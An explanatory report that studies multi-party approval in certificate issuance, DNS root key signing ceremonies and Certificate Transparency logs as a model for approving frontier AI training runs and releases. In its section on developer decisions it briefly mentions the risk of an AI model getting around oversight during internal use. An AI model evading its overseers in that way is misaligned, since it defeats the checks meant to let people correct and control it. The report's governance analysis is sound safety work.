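# Multi-party approval in certificate issuance as a model for approving AI training runs and releases

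## What certificate authorities sign and what AI developers decide

Under multi-party approval, an action goes ahead only when several people or bodies consent to it. Certificate authorities (CAs), the organisations that browsers and other software trust to vouch for the identity of websites, apply this rule to their most valuable secrets, the keys they sign with. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, face decisions that seem similar. Someone must approve a training run that may produce a dangerous model before it begins, and someone must approve the resulting model before staff, customers or the public can use it. Whether the CAs' arrangement would suit those decisions depends on what a CA's approvers approve, which is narrower than it first appears.

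A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website, person or organisation. Without one, a browser could set up an encrypted connection to an impostor. The common rules for website certificates are in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*. The Forum is a voluntary organisation of certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers, and its rules bind a CA only because browser makers adopt and enforce them.

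### One request, from application to browser

Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes how the operator of example.com would get a certificate from Let's Encrypt, a free CA. The operator runs a small program on the web server. The program first makes a key pair: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The public key is used to check signatures made with the private key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

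Signing takes two steps. First, a hash function reduces the document to a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits whatever the document's length, and changing one letter of the document changes the hash completely. The signer then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the document, the signature and the public key can recompute the hash and check whether the signature matches it. The scheme fails if a forger can create two documents with the same hash, because a signature on the harmless one would also be valid for the other. SHA-1, an older hash function, has that weakness, and the Forum set September 2026 as the end of its last permitted uses in certificates.

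The operator's first key pair identifies the operator's account to the CA. The CA now sets a challenge that only someone in control of the site could meet, such as placing a certain file at a certain address on example.com. It looks for the file from several points on the internet at once, because this check has to run over an unencrypted connection and an attacker near one of those points could fake the answer. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, the CA logs how many remote points agreed with its main one, so an entry of "3/4" means that three of the four remote points agreed.

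Next the program sends a signing request, which contains the name example.com and a public key for the website. The request comes with two signatures, one made with the website's private key and one with the account key. The CA verifies both signatures and runs software that tests whether the draft certificate has the required format. It then signs the certificate and returns it. It also sends a copy to public logs. No employee looks at any of this. *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by the system's creators, calls checking and issuance "fully robotic".

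An intermediate key signed example.com's certificate. Its authority comes from a root key, which CAs use mainly to sign the certificates of intermediate keys. The Forum forbids CAs to sign website certificates with a root key. Browser makers include the root's certificate, which contains its public key, in their software. When a visitor opens example.com, the server sends the website's certificate and the intermediate's. The browser checks the website's certificate against the intermediate's public key, and the intermediate's certificate against the root's public key. It also checks the name and the dates, has the server prove that it holds the private key matching the website's certificate, and opens the page without a warning.

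A thief with a copy of the root key could create new intermediates, and through them a certificate for any website. CAs therefore keep their private keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that hold a key and use it without revealing it. The Forum requires a device validated to level 3 of FIPS 140, a US government standard for such equipment, or to a comparable international standard. An HSM makes the key very hard to steal, but it offers much less protection against someone who is allowed to operate the device and should not be. CAs address that risk with rules about people.

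### What a second person is for

Google's engineers use similar rules for risky changes to their own systems. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, explains what the engineers hope to gain from these rules and discusses three dangers throughout.

One threat is a dishonest insider, who has legitimate access and means harm. Requiring another person's approval forces the insider to recruit or deceive a colleague. Another threat is an outsider who gets hold of an employee's password, access card or computer, and whose requests the system cannot distinguish from the employee's. A second approver helps here only if the attacker has to break into something else to obtain that approval. Barrett and colleagues point out that in a large organisation all the approvers often use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise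 them all. They propose that the person making the request confirm it on a separate, hardened phone, but this does not protect against a dishonest insider.

The last danger is an honest mistake, such as a mistyped command. A second person will catch it only if they look at the action and understand it. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer approvals of small, exactly specified actions to approvals of broad access, because an approver who sees the exact command knows what they are consenting to. They also warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or someone "standing over their desk", and that an approval system has little value if nobody can say no.

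Organisations have several rules to choose from, and people often run the names together.

**Dual control** means that an action requires two people to act together. In its *dual control* entry, the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, gives the example of a cryptographic key that no single person may access or use. For example, a CA might keep a backup of its root key in a safe with two locks and give two officers the key to one lock each, so that neither can open the safe alone. The Forum requires at least dual control whenever a CA backs up, stores or recovers a private key.

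**Separation of duties** means that the person who prepares or checks a request may not also authorise it. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example that the person who prepares a paycheck should not also authorise it. The two people do different jobs and act separately. A clerk might fill in the amount on Monday, and a manager might release the money on Tuesday. The rule does not stop a clerk and manager who agree to steal, since the control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says it reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion".

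**m-of-n approval** means that at least m of n named approvers must agree. For example, if five officers each hold a smart card and the HSM starts only when any three cards are present, the rule is 3-of-5. A thief would need three cards. Work can continue with two officers absent, but three can block it by refusing. In general, m approvers can act and n − m + 1 can prevent action, so a higher threshold makes abuse harder but obstruction easier.

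Usage varies, and NIST counts the two-person rule as a kind of separation of duties in which any authorised user may go first and any different authorised user second. Threshold approval and separation of duties are still worth distinguishing, because a threshold by itself only sets how many people must approve. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, the officer who drafted a request can be one of the three approvers unless a separation-of-duties rule forbids it.

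The definitions also differ in what they expect of the people involved. The payment-card entry requires that nobody can get at the key alone. NIST's entry for *dual authorization* adds that each of the two people must be capable of detecting "incorrect or unauthorized security procedures", so a person who merely turns a key on request would not qualify. But even this higher standard concerns only procedure. A witness can confirm that the right officers opened the right safe and followed the script without having any view on whether what they signed was true.

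### Controlling the key and judging the request

CAs separate the job of deciding who can use a key from the job of deciding whether a request should be signed, and sometimes different organisations do the two jobs. The Forum's rules define a registration authority as a body that identifies and authenticates applicants but "does not sign or issue Certificates". A CA may pay an outside firm to verify a company's identity, but the CA itself must check that the applicant controls the domain.

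The rules requiring more than one person apply mostly to a CA's signing key. The Forum requires multi-person control when a CA generates the key and dual control when it backs up or recovers it. A root key is generated in a key ceremony, a scripted session that an auditor witnesses or later reviews on video. For signing with a root key, the Baseline Requirements require an authorised individual to "deliberately issue a direct command", which appears to mean one person. They require no human approver for an ordinary certificate, such as one for example.com.

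CAs can work this way because the judgement is easy. A machine can check whether an applicant controls example.com by fetching a file. When the certificate also names a company, the question is harder, and trained staff, who must pass an examination, do some of the work. They check a government register, a reliable commercial database, a letter from a lawyer or accountant, or the result of a site visit. In each case, the fact exists before the CA checks it, and somebody outside the CA can confirm it. CAs do not certify that the website is honest, so a swindler who controls a domain can pass the domain check, although CAs may flag names that look like phishing for extra scrutiny.

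If the check on example.com goes wrong, the CA will put a genuine signature on a false statement, even if every officer is loyal, the HSM is intact and the ceremony is flawless. Careful checking is also useless if a thief can sign without it. Adding more keyholders helps against the thief, but it helps against false statements only if each keyholder examines the request and has some way to tell a good request from a bad one.

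Launching a large job on a computing cluster or copying a model to public servers requires technical permissions, which an AI developer can split among several people much as a CA splits access to a root key. A CA can also check that an applicant controls a domain by fetching a file from it, but no such check can settle whether a model is safe enough to release, because that depends on how the model will behave in situations that have not happened yet.

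### The decisions an AI developer takes

A developer approves a model through a series of decisions, and the object under review changes along the way.

An AI developer first decides whether to start a training run, during which a computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The finished model does not exist yet, so approvers can judge only a plan, using what they know of earlier models. A certificate authority, by contrast, signs a certificate only after its contents are complete.

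During the run, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can decide at each one whether to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats continuing as a separate decision. It says structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report on the guidelines, says that they also cover starting a run, and that a run is to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.

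The developer then releases the model, first to its own staff and later to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly divides its safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment. These boundaries matter because a model can be dangerous before its public launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two thresholds of capability. If a model reaches "High", the company withholds deployment until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

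A developer can release a model externally in two ways. It can offer the model through an interface, so that customers send requests to the developer's computers and never hold the weights, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run. The clearest difference is that the developer can shut off access through the interface but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

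| Decision | What the developer can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Stop the run and delete the weights | The cost, and anything the model did outside its test environment |
| Continue past a checkpoint | Return to the earlier saved weights | The same, for the stretch since the checkpoint |
| Allow internal use | Withdraw staff access | Code, research and decisions that the model has already influenced |
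| Release through an interface | Restrict or switch off the service | Harm already done with it, and every output that customers kept |
| Publish the weights | Remove the official download | Every copy that anyone has made |

CAs can also undo a mistake more easily than AI developers can. A CA that learns its check of a domain was unreliable must revoke the certificate within 24 hours. For most other faults, such as inaccurate information, the limit is five days. To revoke a certificate, the CA publishes a notice that browsers can consult. A certificate issued by mistake expires even if nobody notices the mistake, and it expires sooner than it used to. The Forum caps a website certificate issued now at 200 days, and the cap falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

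An AI developer could copy this pattern at every stage up to and including release through an interface. For example, each approval could expire at the next checkpoint, or after a fixed number of weeks in service, and the approvers would then have to consent again. No such rule could control published weights, because a computer running a downloaded copy of a model need not check with anybody. Revocation works on certificates because a browser checks a certificate before relying on it, and browser makers can change what their software accepts.

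## How certificate authorities and the DNS root divide control of signing keys

Certificate authorities (CAs) involve more people the closer an action comes to the root key. Several people generate a root key, two approve certain certificates that name a company, and usually nobody approves an ordinary website certificate. The Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into network addresses, also has a key at the top of a chain of trust. Its operators go further than the CAs' common rules by letting outsiders hold the cards that switch on the signing device and by broadcasting the signing on the internet.

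### How many people each step takes

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) require a CA to define "trusted roles" for the employees and contractors who build and run the systems that issue certificates or hold root keys. The CA must document what each role may do, give it no more access than it needs, and divide the work so that "no single person has complete control over sensitive operations".

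That last requirement dates from June 2025, when the CA/Browser Forum (2025) used it to replace a requirement to assign the roles in line with multi-party control. Under multi-party control, two or more authorised people must each log in with their own credentials before anyone gets access. Separation of duties is looser because the two people need not act together. The Forum kept multi-party control for physical access to any system that holds a root key.

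Two people must be involved in physically reaching a root system, but only one authorised individual has to command each signature by a root key, and the rule on root signing does not require the other person to examine what is being signed. The multi-party rule also covers only physical access. The Forum requires root systems to be on a physically separate network from the CA's other equipment, but it does not require all of them to be disconnected from every network.

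The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) require a certificate authority (CA) to always generate its keys under "multiple person control and split knowledge". Split knowledge means that no one person knows enough to reconstruct the key. For a root key, the CA must also follow a written script and obtain an auditor's report on the session. For an intermediate key that the CA will use itself, the Forum only recommends a script and either an auditor's attendance or a video.

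The CA/Browser Forum doesn't say how many people "multiple" means. Its rules have a section headed "Private key (n out of m) multi-person control" (m-of-n in this report's notation), but the section is blank. The Forum explains that it took its headings from a standard outline for such policies and left some sections blank until it decides whether to regulate them. A CA therefore chooses its own threshold, and 2-of-3 and 5-of-9 would both seem to comply.

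The section "Roles requiring separation of duties" is also blank in the rules for ordinary website certificates. The Forum has filled it in for extended validation certificates, which require the CA to investigate a company's identity more thoroughly, and for the equivalent certificates that software makers use to sign programs. For both, the CA must ensure that no one person can "single-handedly validate and authorize" a certificate. In the Forum's example, one specialist verifies all the information about the applicant and a second approves issuance. One of them may also do the final cross-check, so no third person is needed.

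| Step | People the Forum requires |
|---|---|
| Generate a root key | Several, and an auditor who attends or reviews a video |
| Back up, store or recover a CA's private key | At least two |
| Get physical access to a root system | At least two |
| Command a signature with a root key | One |
| Approve an extended validation certificate, for a website or for code | Two |
| Approve another certificate that names a company | No second person |
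| Approve an ordinary website certificate | None |

Of these steps, approving an extended validation certificate is closest to approving an AI model, because the second person judges a request rather than guarding a key. But the second specialist in the Forum's example does not have to collect new evidence. A forged company document that fooled the first specialist may well fool the second, who reads the same file.

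### Machines in place of a second person

For an ordinary website certificate, the CA's software checks that the applicant controls the domain. The Forum has added more machines to this check rather than people, to guard against an attacker who interferes with the route between the CA and the website. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If a network announces a false route, traffic meant for example.com can go to the attacker, who can then answer the CA's check and obtain a genuine certificate for that site. A false route often affects only part of the internet, so a CA that checks from several distant places has a good chance of noticing it.

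Since 15 June 2026, a CA has had to use at least four remote observation points besides its main one. The minimum rises to five on 15 December 2026. If the CA uses up to five remote points, one may disagree with the main point, and if it uses six or more, two may. A CA using the present minimum of four therefore needs three of them to agree with the main point before it can issue a certificate. The remote points that agree must be in the territories of at least two regional internet registries, which distribute internet addresses in different parts of the world. All the points must be at least 500 km apart, and they may not share stored answers, because an attacker who corrupted a shared store would give them all false answers.

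The Forum introduced the quorum gradually. In March 2025 it began requiring at least two remote points but let a CA issue the certificate even if they disagreed with the main one. The result became binding that September, which gave CAs six months to find out how often legitimate requests would fail before a failure could block a certificate. The minimum rose to three remote points in March 2026.

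An attacker now has to falsify the domain check at the main vantage point and three remote ones, but can block a certificate by disrupting any two remote points. The CA/Browser Forum allows a CA to retry immediately and as often as it likes, provided that each attempt reaches the quorum without counting agreements from earlier ones. A CA can also reuse a successful domain check for up to 200 days, so many certificates are issued without a fresh check. That period will shrink to 10 days in March 2029.

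The points count as distinct if they are far enough apart, even if they all run the same software, so a fault in that software could make them all wrong at once. The CA's audit also does not cover the computers that do this work, except for certain listed safeguards.

The owner of a domain can also name the CAs that may issue certificates for it, in a DNS entry called a CAA record, and any other CA must then refuse. CAs look up this record from several places as well. The record gives a veto to someone outside the CA who would suffer from a false certificate, and the veto works even if the owner doesn't know about the request.

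The quorum is useful because every vantage point checks the same simple fact, such as whether a certain file is at a certain address, and the main doubt is whether the answer came from the right place. Repeating a safety test on an AI model from five cities would add very little, because the doubt there is whether the test measures the right thing.

Since March 2026, CAs have also had to verify digital signatures on the DNS answers that their main observation point uses for domain checks, if the domain's owner has set up signing. The chain of signatures leads to a single key for the whole DNS, so the CAs' automated checks now rely partly on the people who look after that key.

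### Who controls the DNS root key

The root zone, the top level of the DNS, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .nl. Verisign, an American company, signs the zone's contents with a working key. The root key, officially the "key signing key", signs Verisign's working keys but not the list of servers. Computers that check DNS signatures store the public half of the root key, much as browsers store CAs' root certificates.

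As CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains, Verisign changes its working key every three months, and each new key needs a signature from the root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) provides this signature through Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an organisation under contract to the internet coordination body ICANN. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the signing sessions back to June 2010, usually four a year. They take place at two secure sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

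Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), switching on an HSM that holds the root key requires three of seven "Crypto Officers". The officers must come from different organisations, none of them affiliated with those that run the system ("organizationally separate parties not affiliated with PTI, ICANN, or Verisign"). The Forum's rules for CAs don't set this condition, so the keyholders can all be employees of the CA.

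Each site has its own seven officers, and nobody may serve at both, so there are fourteen in total. They are volunteers from the internet's technical community and have no contractual duty to attend. Under the 3-of-7 rule, a ceremony can go ahead with four officers absent, so blocking it would take five.

A separate group of seven outsiders can help rebuild the system after a disaster. IANA's staff encrypt the backups of the root key and use secret sharing to split the decryption key among the seven, so that any five shares can reconstruct it. The holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. The higher threshold makes sense because nobody should need this key in an ordinary quarter, so delay matters less, while a theft would be just as harmful.

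IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) calls for at least nine people at a signing, including three Crypto Officers. The other six are an administrator who runs the session, two internal witnesses, one controller for each of two safes, and a technician.

### A signing, step by step

1. **The request.** Verisign sends IANA a file with the public halves of the working keys it wants signed. IANA's staff compute the file's SHA-256 hash and confirm it with Verisign through another channel, such as a telephone call. They also write a script for the ceremony that lists every action.

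2. **Entry.** The administrator enters the ceremony room with an internal witness, and neither may be there alone. The safes are in a cage inside that room, and the same rule applies to the cage. The officers and safe controllers need an escort throughout.

3. **The safes.** One controller opens the equipment safe, which holds the HSM. Another opens the credentials safe, which contains a deposit box for each officer. Nobody may act as controller for both safes.

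4. **The deposit boxes.** Each box has a lock that needs two keys, one from the administrator and one from the officer. The officer's smart card is inside in a sealed, numbered bag. Those present inspect the seal and compare the number with the record from the last ceremony.

5. **Activation.** The participants insert three officers' cards into the HSM, one after another. If the device asks for a PIN, it is 11223344 for every card. IANA prints this number in its public policy, so the security depends on possession of the cards and the PIN adds nothing. At least three officers must stay for as long as the HSM is active.

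6. **Checking the request.** The administrator's team loads Verisign's file from a portable drive. Software checks that Verisign holds the private half of each key it has submitted. Then a representative of Verisign whom the participants know reads out the file's hash, in person or over a loudspeaker telephone, and the participants compare it with the hash on the signing computer. The procedure also allows an automatic check that links the request to Verisign's previous one.

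7. **Signing and closing.** The HSM signs the keys, and the staff export the result and switch the device off. They seal the HSM and the cards in new numbered bags and return them to the safes before anyone leaves.

The signatures cover a quarter in nine slots of about ten days, and each signature is valid for 21 days. If IANA stopped holding ceremonies, the valid signatures would run out, so Verisign could not rely on an old approval indefinitely.

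The hash comparison shows that the file on the signing computer is the one Verisign sent. It can't show that Verisign will put correct entries in the root zone over the next three months. The Crypto Officers approve the use of a key for a limited period, and Verisign alone then uses it to sign those entries. A similar check before the release of an AI model could confirm that the file being released is the one evaluators tested, but not whether the tests were good.

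ICANN's staff carry out the signing, and the officers never handle the root key directly. A serving officer explains this in *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, and describes the job as a combination of keyholder and observer. An officer who dislikes what is happening can speak up or withhold a card. If something departs from the script, however, the administrator alone decides what to do, after consulting an internal witness. This gives one person a lot of discretion in a system built around shared control, and the main safeguard is that many people are watching.

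Some people watch the DNS root key ceremonies from home. For the most recent ceremony, held in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the script before and after participants annotated it, and the computer logs. It also provides the signing computer's operating system and its hash so that outsiders can inspect the software. External witnesses, including auditors, attest that the participants followed the procedure.

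According to the logs from that day, IANA was in the middle of replacing the root key. As an additional precaution, the participants signed separate sets of keys for moving to the next phase, staying in the current one and backing out, so that anyone who later had to reverse the change would already have the signatures.

### Opening the boxes without the officers

IANA needs a way to open the safes and deposit boxes without the people who usually open them, because keys get lost and officers resign. If an officer's key is unavailable, staff may force the box open, check its contents and replace the lock. An administrator must run the operation and an internal witness must attend in person. IANA's staffing table for such recoveries also lists one Crypto Officer, fewer than the three needed to switch on the HSM. Staff have used this option at least twice. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management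 in 2020*, a presentation by the head of IANA's services, mentions that they drilled out the boxes of two officers who had resigned.

The 3-of-7 rule does not physically prevent the operators from using the key. Enough staff acting together could get at the cards if they controlled the building and had a drill. Davies writes that any unauthorised access is undesirable, but that undetected access is "what we are primarily designing against", because IANA can replace the key if it finds out. The sealed bags, cameras and outside witnesses are meant to make a secret break-in very difficult.

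Detection helps only if someone can act on it in time. Replacing the root key means updating the copy stored on computers worldwide. IANA generated the key for its first replacement in October 2016 and completed the change in 2018. It generated another new key in April 2024, and the replacement was still in progress in November 2026. An emergency replacement would presumably be faster, but with more risk of cutting off computers that had not updated. An AI developer that discovered an improper release of weights would be worse off, because issuing new weights would not disable the copies already released.

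On 11 February 2020, the day before a DNS root signing ceremony, a safe's lock registered the correct combination but would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the ceremony took place four days late. The visiting officers normally stayed only for the ceremony and one spare day, so the organisers also had to keep enough of them in town. *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an officer's account published by APNIC, reports that they found three, exactly the number they needed.

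The pandemic then made it unsafe to bring the officers together for the April ceremony. IANA's facilities were designed to work in a disaster without the usual number of officers, but Davies admits that nobody had properly defined what counted as a disaster. His team considered drilling the boxes open and holding the ceremony with fewer than three officers. In the end, four of seven officers sent their credentials to four substitutes in Los Angeles, and the ceremony moved from Culpeper to El Segundo. Kühne reports in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that the substitutes were IANA staff. Everyone in the room worked for PTI or ICANN. The officers followed by video and could interrupt.

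The operators still had enough cards, but for that session their own staff held them. Although the threshold was unchanged, the approvals were much less independent, because an officer on a video call can object but cannot take back a card. The officers had at least consented to the transfer, ICANN's board had approved the plan, and the public could watch. Given the alternatives, I would not call the arrangement a failure. But it shows why a rule for AI approvals would have to specify who may stand in for an absent approver, as well as how many approvals are needed.

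The team also signed nine months' worth of keys at once, to avoid meeting again before February 2021, and released the signatures to Verisign in three-month instalments. IANA had amended its policy on 7 April, sixteen days before the ceremony, to allow for extra signatures, according to its change log. The current policy allows them only if both operators consent and their executives approve.

Davies concludes from the episode that spreading the officers around the world makes collusion harder but also makes recovery harder when nobody can travel. But the officer writing for APNIC in 2025 points out that both sites are in the United States, so a single government could keep foreign officers out.

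### What an audit can establish

CAs' arrangements are less public than IANA's, and outsiders depend more on auditors to learn whether a CA follows its own rules. Some audits follow WebTrust, a programme associated with the American and Canadian institutes of accountants, and others follow criteria set by the European standards body ETSI. The CA/Browser Forum defines an audit report as an auditor's opinion on whether a CA's "processes and controls comply" with the Forum's mandatory rules.

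Certificate authorities must record each approval and rejection of a certificate request, the checks behind it and the staff involved, and keep the records for at least two years after the certificate expires. An auditor can therefore sample extended validation certificates and see whether two people handled each one, but can't tell from the second person's name whether that person read the file before approving it.

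The CA also keeps these records itself. The CA/Browser Forum requires CAs to monitor the integrity of their logging in a way that can identify tampering, either continuously by software or through a staff review at least every 31 days. It recommends, but does not require, that CAs store old logs so that they can't be changed without approval. DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, had passed its audits before an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates in 2011.

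The rules and audits don't show how many bad signatures the second person has prevented. A CA's log of rejected requests mixes attempted fraud with typing errors, and it has no entry for an employee who gives up on a theft because it would need an accomplice. Comparing CAs with and without dual control would help, but every CA that browsers trust is supposed to have it. Public certificate logs help outsiders find bad certificates that were issued, but not those that dual control prevented.

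The DNS root has the better record of the two because anyone can inspect it. Its operators have run a procedure with nine or more participants for sixteen years, and Davies said in 2020 that until that year they had solved every problem on the day it arose. This is strong evidence that shared control can work on a quarterly schedule, but weak evidence that it stops thieves, since nobody knows whether any have tried.

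## Public logs that reveal wrongly issued certificates

Outsiders can inspect certificates more easily than a CA's own approval records, because browser makers have pushed CAs to publish certificates in public, searchable logs. This system is called Certificate Transparency, and Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces it to the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar.

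*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the technical specification for the logs and states that they "do not themselves prevent misissuance". They are meant to let the people named in a certificate find out that it exists. The logs Chrome accepts today follow the first version of the specification or a newer variant, but they all build the record the same way.

### A tree of eight certificates

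Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The log's software hashes each one, which gives H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. Together the hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its tree head.

```
                    H1-8
             /                \
          H1-4                H5-8
         /    \              /    \
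      H1-2    H3-4        H5-6    H7-8
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     H1  H2  H3  H4      H5  H6  H7  H8
```

The log's operator signs the tree head and publishes it. Changing one letter of certificate 3 would change H3, and therefore H3-4, H1-4 and H1-8, so anyone who had kept the old tree head could detect the change.

Someone who has certificate 3 and the tree head can check that the certificate is in the log without downloading the other seven:

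1. They hash certificate 3 to get H3.
2. The operator supplies H4. Hashing H3 and H4 together gives H3-4.
3. The operator supplies H1-2. Hashing it with H3-4 gives H1-4.
4. The operator supplies H5-8. Hashing H1-4 with it gives H1-8, which should match the signed head.

Three hashes are enough because each one takes the checker up one of the three levels. The operator can't feasibly invent three hashes that lead from a missing certificate to the right head. Each doubling of the log adds one level, so a log of n certificates needs about log₂ n hashes. A million is just under 2²⁰, so twenty hashes are enough for a million certificates, which is 640 bytes with SHA-256. Before hashing, the software puts one byte in front of each certificate and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a certificate.

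The operator must also be able to show, with a consistency proof, that it has only ever added entries. Suppose the log held six certificates yesterday and holds eight today. Yesterday's head was the hash of H1-4 and H5-6. The operator now supplies H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The checker combines the first two and should get yesterday's head. The checker then combines H5-6 with H7-8, and combining H1-4 with the result should give today's head. If the operator had replaced certificate 2 overnight, no value of H1-4 would produce both heads. A consistency proof for a million certificates takes at most 21 hashes.

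### Timestamps and witnesses

When a browser opens a page, it normally checks the signatures on the logs' timestamps in the certificate instead of asking for either proof, so the page opens without delay. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends the logs a signed draft, called a precertificate. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry, and the CA puts the timestamps in the finished certificate. If an operator later can't prove that the entry is in the tree, the timestamp is evidence that the operator broke that commitment.

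Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three logs for a longer one. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome rejects a certificate that doesn't meet these requirements, but it stops checking if its list of logs hasn't been updated for 70 days. Google decides which logs are on that list. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, uses the same list but may disqualify a log itself, according to *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025).

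Neither kind of proof rules out a log with two histories. A dishonest operator could keep one tree that contains a false certificate for example.com and another that omits it, then show the first to the browser under attack and the second to the website's owner. Each tree would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues accept that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedy to other work.

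One remedy is a witness, an independent organisation that stores the last tree head it saw. When the operator presents a new head, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs only if the new tree extends the old one. If browsers accept only heads with the witness's signature, the operator has to show everyone the same history or get the witness to collude. A browser could also require signatures from m of n witnesses. This would be an unusually easy form of multi-party approval, because a computer can do all the checking and signing, and no witness has to judge whether a certificate is right.

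Chrome's policy doesn't require witness signatures. For now it relies on separate operators, who would have to collude, and on audits of the timestamps. Ristić (2022) reports in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* that Chrome introduced these audits in March 2021 and stopped requiring one of the logs to be Google's in April 2022.

### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the American CA Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. It was for an extended validation certificate, a type that Chrome had required to be logged since January of that year, so it appeared in two public logs, where Google's staff found it. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced the discovery on 18 September in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. The precertificate was valid for only one day, and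 Google had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

Symantec's staff had issued it while testing a product. Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (first dated 2 October 2015) describes a review of more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995. The review found 23 that staff should not have issued: six for Google, seven for the browser maker Opera and ten for three other organisations. Google's engineers then found several more in the public logs with "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*).

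Google shared these with other browser makers on 6 October, and Symantec reopened its investigation two days later. On 12 October, Symantec reported another 164 certificates for domains belonging to 76 owners, and 2,548 for unregistered domains. (Sleevi gives the last figure as 2,458, so one of the two figures probably has swapped digits.) Outsiders using a public log had quickly found certificates that Symantec missed despite having full access to its own records.

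Symantec had an approval process for test certificates, which staff were supposed to use only for domains the company owned. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, some testers could use old tools to obtain certificates without review. The staff who were supposed to verify requests sometimes skipped steps when a colleague was asking, or requested the certificates themselves. Mozilla dates the practice from April 2009 to September 2015, so internal approval failed for more than six years, while the log exposed the google.com precertificate in four days.

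Symantec dismissed three employees. Google demanded an outside audit and told Symantec to log all its new certificates from 1 June 2016, or Google's products might warn users about the unlogged ones. In January 2017 an investigation began into CrossCert, a Korean partner that could issue certificates under Symantec's authority. The investigation eventually confirmed 127 wrongly issued certificates. Some CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in the issuing software, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

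Several browser makers then agreed to withdraw trust from Symantec's root keys. Mozilla planned that in May 2018 Firefox would start rejecting certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018, three years after the first discovery, it would start rejecting nearly all the rest. Losing browsers' trust can end a CA's business, because visitors to its customers' websites see a security warning. These warnings also hurt the customers, who have done nothing wrong, so the browser makers gave them time to switch to another CA.

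The logs have since made this sanction more precise. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Chrome can set a cut-off date for a CA. Chrome still accepts certificates issued on or before that date until they expire, but rejects later ones. It takes the date from the log's timestamp, so the CA can't avoid the cut-off by backdating certificates.

### Fina and the address 1.1.1.1

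Detection took much longer in the second case. Between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025, Fina, a Croatian financial agency that runs a CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Millions of devices use the public DNS service at this address, which is run by the American network company Cloudflare. An attacker with one of the certificates and its private key could have impersonated the service, but only by intercepting traffic from a device that trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, while Chrome, Firefox, and Apple's and Android's systems did not.

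Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, but the first public alarm came more than eighteen months after the first certificate, in a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received reports through its programme for security researchers on 2 and 3 September and misjudged both. Also on 3 September, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a public mailing list that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare's staff saw this message and replied within about half an hour. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Within a day or so, other readers of the list had found more faulty certificates from Fina, including one for an Oracle address and some for names containing spaces.

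Cloudflare was well placed to notice wrongly issued certificates because it runs logs and offers customers a service that alerts them to new certificates for their domains. But the service didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare also hadn't turned on alerts for all of its own domains, and it has so many that its staff couldn't review every alert by hand.

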